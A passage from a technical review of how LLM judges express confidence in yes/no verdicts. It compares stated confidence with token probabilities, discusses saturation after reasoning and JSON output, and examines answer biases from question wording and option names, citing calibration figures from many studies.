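| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average error was 0.12 for the stated probability and 0.27 for the token probability. These averages give each row equal weight. Most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting rows by their number of predictions, as ECE does, would probably have raised the token probability's average error.

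The stated probability also seems more informative than the token probability here. Response A was better in 12% of the pairs in the bottom row for stated probabilities and 76% of those in the top row. For token probabilities, the range was only 31% to 61%.

Landesberg asked directly for the probability of a named outcome, which avoids having to convert a confidence scale. But Landesberg doesn't name the judge in the calibration table. The main pairwise experiment used GPT-5, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-5 returns no log-probabilities. It is therefore unclear which model supplied the token probabilities, and whether the same model supplied both columns.

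Radharapu and colleagues' results with pairwise judges give some support for preferring stated confidence to repeated runs. Across six judges and four datasets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the vote share across ten runs in 18 of 24 cases, but some of the exceptions were large. On human preferences, Qwen 32B had an ECE of 0.194 with stated confidence and 0.083 with repeated runs. The order was reversed for Llama 70B, so the better signal can differ between judges.

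### Why the same answers can produce different winners

Studies often disagree because "the token probability" depends on which text the researchers score, how they read the probability, and what comes before that text in the prompt. Kim and Kang isolated these choices across 20 combinations of five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four question-answering datasets.

The researchers first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Suppose a model is asked which planet is largest and writes "Jupiter" and 0.95. The researchers kept the answer, the 0.95 and the label "correct" fixed, and calculated the model's probability for "Jupiter" in several contexts, including directly after the plain question and after the word "Guess:" in the original prompt.

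| | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the plain question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | – | 0.702 |

On average, stated confidence ranks answers better than the token probability in the first row but worse than the one in the second row. After the plain question, a chat model may assign "Jupiter" a low probability as the first word because it is likely to begin with "The largest planet is", not because it has low confidence in the answer.

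Changing the context moved the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself (0.304). It moved the difference in AUROC by 0.189, more than the original difference of 0.145. As with ECE, the signal with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported. The shifts were at least as large in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

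Most of the increase in the token probability's AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short answer, which raised it by 0.109. Adding the rest of the output template raised it by another 0.040. Asking for a probability changed the AUROC by −0.002, though it did affect the average score.

The text being scored matters too. Some researchers calculate the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang did this in the original prompt, the average token probability fell from 0.732 to 0.273. Scoring the reference answer also changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 4 to 7 of the 20 combinations, depending on the context.

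Stricter marking can also change the result. Requiring an exact match with the reference lowered accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of the datasets. After the plain question, token probabilities were usually below accuracy, so the lower accuracy narrowed the gap and moved the ECE difference by 0.181 in their favour. In the original prompt, both signals were above accuracy, and the difference moved by only 0.005.

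The best signal can depend even on the choice of ranking measure. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement between runs had the highest rank correlation with correctness on hard science questions, but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to discard. The test had only 50 questions, and all the differences were within its wide margins of error.

### How far this applies to a yes or no

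A yes/no verdict avoids several of these problems. It is usually one token long, so researchers don't have to decide how to combine the probabilities of several words, and they can compare it directly with the label. In Kim and Kang's closest test, the models chose a lettered option. The change of context then moved the ECE difference by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved the difference by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. It never changed which signal had the better AUROC.

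Prompt differences could therefore have affected the grading study, although probably less than they affect open questions. Its methods apparently didn't score identical verdicts, because on Beetle the small judges were right on 69.9% of items in the runs that asked for a confidence number and 71.2% in the runs that supplied token probabilities.

Studies also differ in when the model gives the number. The judges in the grading study wrote it in the same output as the verdict, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) collects it with a separate prompt that shows the model its own full response.

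A judge also differs from a model answering trivia in that it assesses text somebody else wrote. Kim and Kang tested this situation by inserting answers after "Guess:" and letting the model state a probability. The model gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of the pairs it gave them less. Wording had a larger effect. On trivia questions, the model's confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher when the answer used the reference's standard form instead of the first listed alternative. These figures may not carry over to a compliance judge, which has the rule in front of it and doesn't have to recall the answer. But they are a reason to test whether the judge's confidence changes when a response meets the same criterion in different words.

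### Yes/no judgments against a source text

Hsiao reports calibration figures for recent commercial judges on a task closer to compliance checking, which was deciding whether generated text was faithful to its source. The judges answered True or False with a confidence from 0 to 100 on 2,700 examples from nine tasks in AggreFact, a collection of factual consistency tests. One prompt included an explanation of how to use the confidence scale. The other added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for True and then for False before deciding.

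| Judge | ECE, basic prompt | ECE, warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| o1 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.177 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.127 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.112 |

These figures use groups of equal size, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the grading study. Newer models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-5.4 had a higher ECE than GPT-4o under both prompts.

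The warning accounts for nearly all the improvement. On its own, it reduced ECE by 0.045 for the five older models and 0.036 for the five newer ones, while the debate alone made almost no difference. Telling a judge that it is overconfident apparently works as a crude recalibration without labels. But the warning is the same however overconfident the judge is, so it could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident. The full prompt reduced the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points but raised the newer models' by 0.7.

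Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities for leading commercial models. The evidence is narrower than this claim, because the comparison used 1-to-5 ratings of summaries. It measured agreement with the order of expert ratings and how much that agreement depended on the subjectivity of the criterion. It therefore doesn't show whether the probability of True or Yes would have been worse calibrated on the faithfulness questions.

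Developers can't use token probabilities with many commercial judges. In Hsiao's survey of interfaces, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20 token probabilities per position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew token probabilities from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

### Choosing a signal for compliance questions

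For a developer with no labelled items, stated confidence is the most defensible choice when the judge reasons first or writes JSON, because the grading study tested those conditions. When the judge answers with one word, it is still unclear which signal is best calibrated, because none of these studies compares the judge's normalized yes probability with a stated probability on policy items. Xie and colleagues tested general response criteria but reported accuracy, not calibration.

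Stated confidence was the best calibrated signal in the grading study, but it still wasn't good enough for automatic decisions. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated what share of verdicts a developer could accept automatically while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%. With the large judges' stated confidence, the share was 31.0% on SciEntsBank, 16.6% on Beetle and 3.8% on RiceChem, the dataset most like a checklist applied to long responses. With token probabilities, the shares were 19.8%, 1.2% and zero. Repeated runs allowed almost no automatic decisions on any dataset, because even unanimous verdicts were wrong too often.

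One confidence cutoff may not suit every kind of response either. The same researchers tested whether features of the answer, question or rubric item changed how well confidence predicted accuracy. On RiceChem, 43.9% of the tests on stated confidence were significant, compared with 12.4% of those on token probabilities, which may have varied too little to show such effects. A developer who relies on stated confidence should at least check short and long responses separately.

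These figures all concern confidence in the verdict and can hide missed violations. The grading study doesn't report calibration separately for yes and no, but a developer should, whichever signal the judge provides.

A developer with labelled items can compare the signals on the same verdicts. If the interface returns token probabilities, a single run can supply both scores. The judge writes its verdict and then states the probability that the criterion is met, and the software reads the probability of "yes" from the verdict. The developer can fit a correction to each score on some of the items and compare the results on the rest. The prompt must stay the same afterwards. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in another, the Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average depending on the method and direction.

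A few hundred labels are usually enough to detect a large difference in calibration, but not a small difference in ranking. With 300 labelled verdicts, 75 of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.036. On RiceChem, the AUROC of the large judges' token probabilities was only 0.032 higher than that of their stated confidence. If the difference is that small, the developer can choose the cheaper score, or combine both scores in a logistic regression and check on separate items whether that helps.

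## Whether the verdict token still carries uncertainty after reasoning and formatting

In the student-grading study, the large judges apparently gave nearly every verdict a token probability close to 1, although about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Crowding of probabilities near 0 or 1 is called *saturation*. It has three likely causes: the judge reasons before its verdict, it writes the verdict in a format such as JSON, or its training made it overconfident. It matters which cause is responsible, because a developer can change the prompt and the format but usually not the training.

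### What the token measures after an argument

When a judge reasons first, the verdict token's probability only measures how likely "yes" is given the argument the judge has just written. If the judge has argued that "someone" must mean a doctor, "yes" might have a probability of 0.999, because "no" would contradict the previous sentence. If arguments of this kind are wrong a quarter of the time, the verdict has a 0.75 chance of being right.

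Averaging over several runs can recover some of that doubt. Here is an invented example with five runs for each of three responses.

| Response | Probability of yes after each argument | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor today" | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 0.999 |
| "You may want to have someone take a look at it" | 0.999, 0.999, 0.002, 0.998, 0.001 | 0.600 |
| "A pharmacist can recommend something" | 0.999, 0.998, 0.999, 0.999, 0.998 | 0.999 |

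A single run could easily give 0.999 for all three responses. Averaging the runs shows that the second response is a close call, but not that the third verdict is wrong, because the judge treats a pharmacist as a doctor every time. The averages are almost identical to the share of yes verdicts (5, 3 and 5 out of 5), so when the judge reasons first, reading the token probabilities adds almost nothing to counting the answers.

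In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The model wrote its reasoning in one JSON field and its verdict in a later one. Across 279 answers, the lowest probability of the written verdict was 0.99998. In 57 cases the model chose "supports" or "refutes" although the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most probable tokens.

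Xu also had verdicts from the same model on a different hosting service, with the same prompt and cases. Both services always chose the most probable token, but 62 of the 279 verdicts differed. So a probability above 0.99998 didn't reliably predict even the same model's answer on another service. Presumably, small numerical differences changed the reasoning early on, which then changed the verdict.

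### Reasoning narrows the spread

A judge's *judgment distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to all the scores it could write. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares these distributions with and without a brief explanation before the score. The table shows their average standard deviation on RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, so the largest possible value is 0.5.

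| Judge and task | Reasoning first | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

Reasoning narrowed the spread in all 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report, including those on MT-Bench, a second set of human preferences. This may be fine, since reasoning might resolve a real doubt, but it would be a problem if the spread narrowed just as much when the reasoning was wrong.

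Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found evidence that answer-token probabilities become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones after reasoning, in models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence signal by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On general-knowledge questions about photos, the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.498 when Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly and 0.141 when it reasoned first.

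Welch and colleagues then masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The score rose to 0.475, compared with 0.210 when they masked an equal number of random tokens. Most of the damage to the score therefore came from the reasoning already stating the answer, which they call "implicit answer conditioning". Masking would be harder to apply to a judge, because reasoning can make the verdict clear without containing the word "yes".

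### Training adds overconfidence of its own

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through *instruction tuning*, which usually combines example answers with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The standard references on how this affects calibration are Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and the calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites both for the finding that preference training can concentrate a model's output probabilities on fewer answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 report for the point that tuning can damage calibration even while it improves accuracy.

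*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeated the comparison on newer models. Six pairs of base and tuned models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers measured the probability of the answer letter. The models wrote no reasoning and no JSON, so neither can explain the differences in ECE.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
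|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning increased ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The effect varies greatly between models. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.421 is close to its error rate of 41.9%, as expected from a model that is certain of every answer. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE of 0.109 is only about half its error rate.

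The results don't show that preference training is the cause, because the tuned models were also trained on example answers. They also cover only models released by 2025. Researchers tested only the tuned versions of the 2026 models in this section, so we can't tell how tuning changed those models' calibration.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared base and tuned models, with and without reasoning. They sampled repeated answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated, and either tuning or reasoning was enough to make calibration unreliable.

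Their explanation is that training on text rewards a model for adjusting its probabilities whenever it can predict how likely it is to give each answer. A base model can often make this prediction when it answers directly, but training can't easily correct a model's confidence when the model still has to work through the problem and so can't predict its answer this way.

Training alone doesn't necessarily make the verdict token useless. Gulati and Wunder tested judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. Most of the judges' yes probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but they still tended to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.87. Saturated yes/no answers aren't new. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports median probabilities above 0.995 for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on causal questions, where their direct answers were right 67%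 and 70% of the time.

### JSON is the least tested suspect

Qi and colleagues associate saturation with structured JSON output, but none of these studies compares the same judge with and without JSON with the reasoning held fixed. There is also reason to doubt that the format alone causes much saturation. Some software enforces a format by blocking every token that would break it, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that this should in principle only filter out invalid tokens. In a yes/no field, the result is the normalized yes probability, which can be as moderate as the 0.60 in the earlier example.

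The order of the JSON fields can have a larger effect. If the reasoning field comes before the verdict field, the judge has to finish its argument before giving a verdict. This order could entirely explain Xu's result. Before using JSON, Xu had asked for a single letter, and each of the other three verdict letters had a probability below one in a billion. The verdict can therefore saturate without JSON, although the judge may have reasoned before it wrote the letter.

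Dropping JSON probably won't make the judge less accurate, and it may help. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems in free text and 51% in the interface's JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a long JSON specification in the prompt, it solved 34%. GPT-4o solved 56%, 51% and 40% under the same three conditions. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that letting models think first almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from structured output. But if the judge still writes its argument before its verdict, removing the JSON is unlikely to restore the verdict token's lost uncertainty.

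### One judge, AUROCs from 0.371 to 0.995

Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed report some of the worst and some of the best results for verdict tokens. Their judge compares a claim with a source text, writes an analysis and gives a yes or no in JSON. They tested it on three public datasets: 1,681 news summaries from SummEval, 500 claims with Wikipedia evidence from FEVER, and 500 claims with biomedical abstracts from SciFact.

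With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 99.4% to 100% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Their AUROC was 0.371 on SummEval, 0.523 on FEVER and 0.511 on SciFact. For three Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49 on SummEval and FEVER.

Saturation can't fully explain these figures, because identical probabilities would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.371 means wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, so the tiny differences above 0.999 contain some information. Platt scaling with a negative multiplier would reverse the ranking and give an AUROC of about 0.63 on SummEval, although Qi and colleagues argue that Platt scaling could not recover any signal because the values have no variance to work with.

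Such a reversal isn't reliable, because the same models' AUROCs were mostly much closer to 0.5 on FEVER. The cause might be a difference between the two verdicts. If a judge's yes verdicts are more confident than its no verdicts but wrong more often, the combined AUROC can fall below 0.5 even if the ranking within each verdict is sound. Calculating AUROC separately for yes and no verdicts would test this.

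The verdict token did much better on the company's own rubrics, which check text about job applicants. Each rubric had about 476 human-labeled items. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini, including those for VERDI, the method Qi and colleagues propose instead.

| What the item checks | Judge's accuracy | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains factual claims | 98.7% | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
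| Claims match the source | 88.1% | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Job details are correct | 82.1% | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
| Skills are relevant | 89.2% | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Text is logically plausible | 91.4% | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Grammar is correct | – | 0.995 | – | 1.000 |
| Avoids overpromising | 96.0% | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

The token probabilities were probably less saturated here. On the item about whether claims match the source, the average token score differed by 0.044 between right and wrong verdicts. A gap that large would be impossible if every probability were above 0.999.

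The order of the fields may be one reason. The sample prompt for that item asks for "final_answer and analysis as JSON". If the judge wrote the fields in that order, the verdict came before the analysis and could still reflect some doubt. Qi and colleagues didn't test a judge without JSON or without reasoning, so their results can't confirm this.

Some of the high scores also rest on very few errors. An accuracy of 98.7% on 476 items leaves about six wrong verdicts. One more error, made with higher confidence than every other verdict, would have reduced the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.78. The kind of item may matter too. It is usually obvious whether a text contains any factual claims, so an unusual case can stand out in the token's probability. Checking each claim against a source requires comparing details, and a mistake in that comparison can lead to a confident but wrong verdict.

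### Reading the token before the reasoning

The most direct remedy is to have the judge answer without reasoning first. Wang and colleagues found that this often made judges more accurate at scoring single responses. They used the mean of the judgment distribution as the score and checked whether the response people preferred scored higher. On RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they used only the most probable score, GPT-4o became slightly less accurate without reasoning, so the benefit depends on using the probabilities.

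Small judges lost accuracy when they chose between two responses without reasoning. Llama fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, fell from 69.7% to 48.8%. Judging a checklist item is more like scoring a single response, but some items need several steps of work. In the image study, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 7 points lower on visual maths and 8 points lower on expert-level questions when it answered directly, but 3 to 4 points higher on pet breeds and general knowledge.

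If the verdict needs reasoning, the developer can ask for the confidence in a separate request that leaves the reasoning out. Welch and colleagues showed the model the question, the image and its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and normalized the probabilities of yes and no. When the model had been prompted to reason, the resulting probability ranked answers better than the original answer's token probability on all four datasets, with scores of 0.314 to 0.557 against 0.123 to 0.241. For a version of the model trained to reason, it ranked them better on three of the four.

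Presenting the verdict as someone else's may help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* put the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then measured the probability the model gave to "true". Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by 0.098 on average. For the advice about the stairs, the second request would contain the response, the item and the sentence "A reviewer answered yes", followed by a question about whether the reviewer was right. Neither study tried this on rubric items.

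### Averaging over arguments

Averaging keeps the accuracy that reasoning provides, but the judge has to write several full arguments. In the image study, reasoning made agreement between ten answers a better signal on three of the four datasets. On visual maths, for example, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684. It fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

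The benefit could be smaller for checklist items, because repeated runs in the student-grading study usually agreed even when the judges were wrong. The average also isn't automatically calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling and found that calibration was still unreliable when the models reasoned first. A developer who averages over arguments should therefore still fit the average to labelled answers.

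### Scoring the argument

VERDI estimates uncertainty from the written analysis instead of the verdict token. It calculates the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It also counts words, hedges, negations and quotations, and combines all seven numbers in a logistic regression fitted to labels. It needs no further calls to the judge.

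On the public datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI reached AUROCs of 0.717, 0.737 and 0.910, far above the token score's. But VERDI was fitted to labels, unlike the token score. On SummEval, reversing Qwen3.5-27B's token ranking would give an AUROC of 0.675, compared with 0.637 for VERDI. On the company's own rubrics, the four simple counts did about as well as all seven numbers (0.843 against 0.832).

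Some of the errors that VERDI detects may be correct verdicts that disagree with outdated labels. Among the company's rubrics, VERDI's largest advantage over the verdict token was on job details, where a stricter prompt had lowered the judge's agreement with the labels from 95.6% to 82.1%. Qi and colleagues attribute that drop to outdated labels. On four other rubrics, prompts that ask for step-by-step checks raised accuracy by 0.2 to 10 points, so these prompts don't generally make the judge less accurate.

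VERDI can't detect an argument that is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. It can also assign too little confidence to a clear verdict. In the paper's example, a generated text makes three claims about a job applicant, and the judge verifies two and finds that the third is invented. If the item requires every claim to be accurate, the answer is clearly no, but VERDI gives it only moderate confidence because the findings are mixed.

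Xu's results support the idea that arguments contain doubts that the verdict leaves out. In one experiment, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side on 27 claims labelled "conflicting", and it had listed evidence for the other side on 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 23 of its 33 such errors. In a separate test on 344 verdicts from three judges, Xu predicted which claims were labelled "conflicting". Adding features of the evidence to the judges' confidence raised AUROC from 0.694 to 0.780.

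Scoring the argument is most useful when the interface hides token probabilities whenever the model reasons, as it does for GPT-5.4-mini. On three rubrics with that judge, VERDI sent 17% to 23% of the verdicts to people, and those included 71% to 88% of the errors. But the fitted weights don't always transfer. Weights from the company's rubrics gave an AUROC of 0.517 on SummEval, barely better than chance, so a developer would need labels from their own checklist to fit the weights.

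## How far the wording of the question moves the answer, and what corrects it

A yes probability also depends on how the developer phrases the question. Suppose the smaller judge gives the advice about the stairs a yes probability of 0.60 on *Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?* The developer then asks *Does the response fail to tell the user to see a doctor?* and gets 0.20. A no to the second question means the response meets the criterion, so the second result implies a 0.80 probability that it does, which contradicts the 0.60 from the first.

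Rewording a question can change the judge's answer through *answer bias*, a tendency to choose an answer for reasons unrelated to the response being judged. The judge may favor the word yes or no, or it may favor an option because of its letter, its place in the list, or a term the option shares with the question. But rewording can also change the question's meaning slightly, and then the answer should change. A developer needs to know which of these happened before correcting anything.

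### Saying no, or rejecting the claim

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. For a contract clause, the neutral prompt asked what kind of clause it was and offered "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table shows how often each model gave the answer that means "void", or its equivalent in the other tasks, on the 3,394 English questions.

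| Model | Neutral prompt | No to "Is it valid?" | Yes to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

Switching from the neutral prompt to the plain yes/no question raised these answers by 31% to 203%. For German and Polish, the changes ranged from −29% to +536%, with no clear pattern.

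Braun concludes that the models lean towards answering "no" in English, whatever the answer means. The last column doesn't fit that conclusion well. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means that the clause is valid, and all five models did this less often than they answered "valid" to the neutral prompt. They rejected the claim that the clause is valid more often even when rejecting it took a "yes", which looks more like a leaning towards rejecting the claim.

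Other explanations are possible. The word "disagree" may have had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered yes 2,003 times to "Is it valid?" and 2,004 times to the opposite question. The neutral prompt also always listed "valid" first, so a bias toward the first option could have inflated the number of "valid" answers.

Some of the extra rejections were correct. With the plain yes/no question, Mistral's correct rejections rose by 181% and its wrong ones by 49%. Gemma's correct rejections rose by 117% and its wrong ones by 330%.

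### Saying no for lack of knowledge

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same factual questions in two formats, one requiring a yes or a no and the other a choice between two full statements. For each format, they calculated an accuracy gap by subtracting accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes from accuracy on those whose right answer was no. Their bias score is half the difference between the two gaps. If a model's gap is 0.20 with yes and no but 0.02 with statements, the score is 0.09.

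They also tested what each model knew about each question. The leaning towards no was strongest where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying a text that contained the answer reduced the leaning but didn't remove it.

Most checklist items resemble this last condition. But if an item needs outside knowledge, such as whether a recommended dose is safe for a child, a "no" may only mean that the judge lacks that knowledge.

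Adding an "Unanswerable" option usually reduced the bias, because a larger share of noes than of yeses moved to it. On questions GPT-4o had no information about and whose right answer was yes, 62% of its noes moved to the new option, compared with 34% of its yeses. But the option also removed correct answers, including 60% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct noes on questions it could answer.

Presenting the answers as "(A) Yes (B) No" usually reduced the leaning for every model except Mistral 7B. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it in most cases.

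### Separating the word from its position

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied several features of the question independently. Ten models in 23 settings answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model, in separate requests, whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and also varied whether the prompt listed yes or no first.

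Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was biased toward answering no and, less strongly, toward whichever answer came last. When yes came first, it supported the same course of action 91 percentage points less often if support meant answering yes than if it meant answering no. When no came first, the gap was about 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the word no, and half their difference, 21 points, is the effect of the order.

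With these prompts, a bias towards the word "yes" looks the same as a bias towards affirming what the question proposes. Huang therefore repeated the test with the letters A and B, varying the order of the options and which letter stood for which answer. In the table, positive numbers show a bias towards yes, the first option or affirming, and negative numbers show a bias towards no or the last option.

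| Model | Gap with yes listed first | Word | Position | Affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −91 | −70 | −21 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −40 | −33 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −8 | −3 | −5 | +42 |

Luna looks nearly unbiased when it answers yes or no, but when it answers with letters it is strongly biased towards affirming whatever the question proposes. One possible reason is that a bias towards affirming and a bias towards the word "no" cancel out when the options are yes and no. If so, a developer who switched to letters to avoid bias would make the answers more biased.

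Reasoning reduced the largest gaps, by 70 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for Haiku 4.5. Song and colleagues got a different result when they prompted older models to reason about facts. Luna's gap stayed at 7 to 9 points at every reasoning effort, but its bias towards affirming fell from 42 points to 22.

### Negative questions

The same researcher later tested eight models in six languages, again on moral questions, and analysed each of the 48 combinations of model and language separately (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*). With plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?", every combination leaned towards no. On average, support for the same judgment was 22 points lower when expressing it required answering yes than when it required answering no. The gap between 0.60 and 0.80 for the advice about the stairs is therefore typical in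 size.

The models had smaller preferences when they chose between two written-out statements. They chose the second statement about 55% of the time and also tended to choose the one containing the term used in the question.

Huang and colleagues then asked negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The measured bias changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations, apparently because "yes" no longer had a fixed meaning. Each reply began with "yes" or "no" and continued as a sentence, so they could compare the two. The first word contradicted the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. In English, a "yes" affirmed the positive claim 99% of the time after "Don't you think ...?" but only 22% after "Do you not agree ...?"

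A checklist should avoid negatively worded questions such as *Doesn't the response tell the user to see a doctor?* If the judge answers only "yes", it is unclear whether it means that the response does or doesn't tell the user to see one.

### Option names that contradict their definitions

Decision models such as Jev let a developer give each option a short name and a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name or the definition determines the answer. They used 1,200 two-way questions about invoices, security alerts, customer complaints and logs of AI agents, which are closer to compliance checks than moral dilemmas are. In one example, "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run" and "no" meant "No human attention is warranted". They then swapped the names and stated the new pairing in the request. A model that follows the definitions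 would still choose the same definition, now under the other name.

| Option names | Jev, decisions changed by the swap | Laya, decisions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% |
| false / true | 31.9% | 49.7% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% |

Swapping yes and no reduced Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581. The AUROC of Laya, an open decision model, fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so Laya mostly ranked the cases in reverse. Running Jev twice on identical requests changed at most 1.3% of its decisions, so chance explains little of Jev's drop.

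Few developers would swap the names on purpose, but they can easily create the same conflict by accident. For example, a developer might ask whether the response tells the user to see a doctor, but define "yes" as "the response breaks the rule" because the dashboard counts violations.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traced the problem to the text that the model receives. Laya's software writes each option as its name followed by its definition. When the researchers removed the name, accuracy no longer depended on it. VON, another open model, normally receives only the definitions, but it became sensitive to the names too when the researchers added them to its input.

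Ordinary language models have the same weakness. In one test, the researchers generated support tickets and stated the escalation rule only in the definitions. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised accuracy from 0.742 to 0.893 for one version of Laya, and from 0.789 to 0.909 for Qwen2.5 7B. Tang and Zheng likewise see the problem as a new case of the label sensitivity already found in language models.

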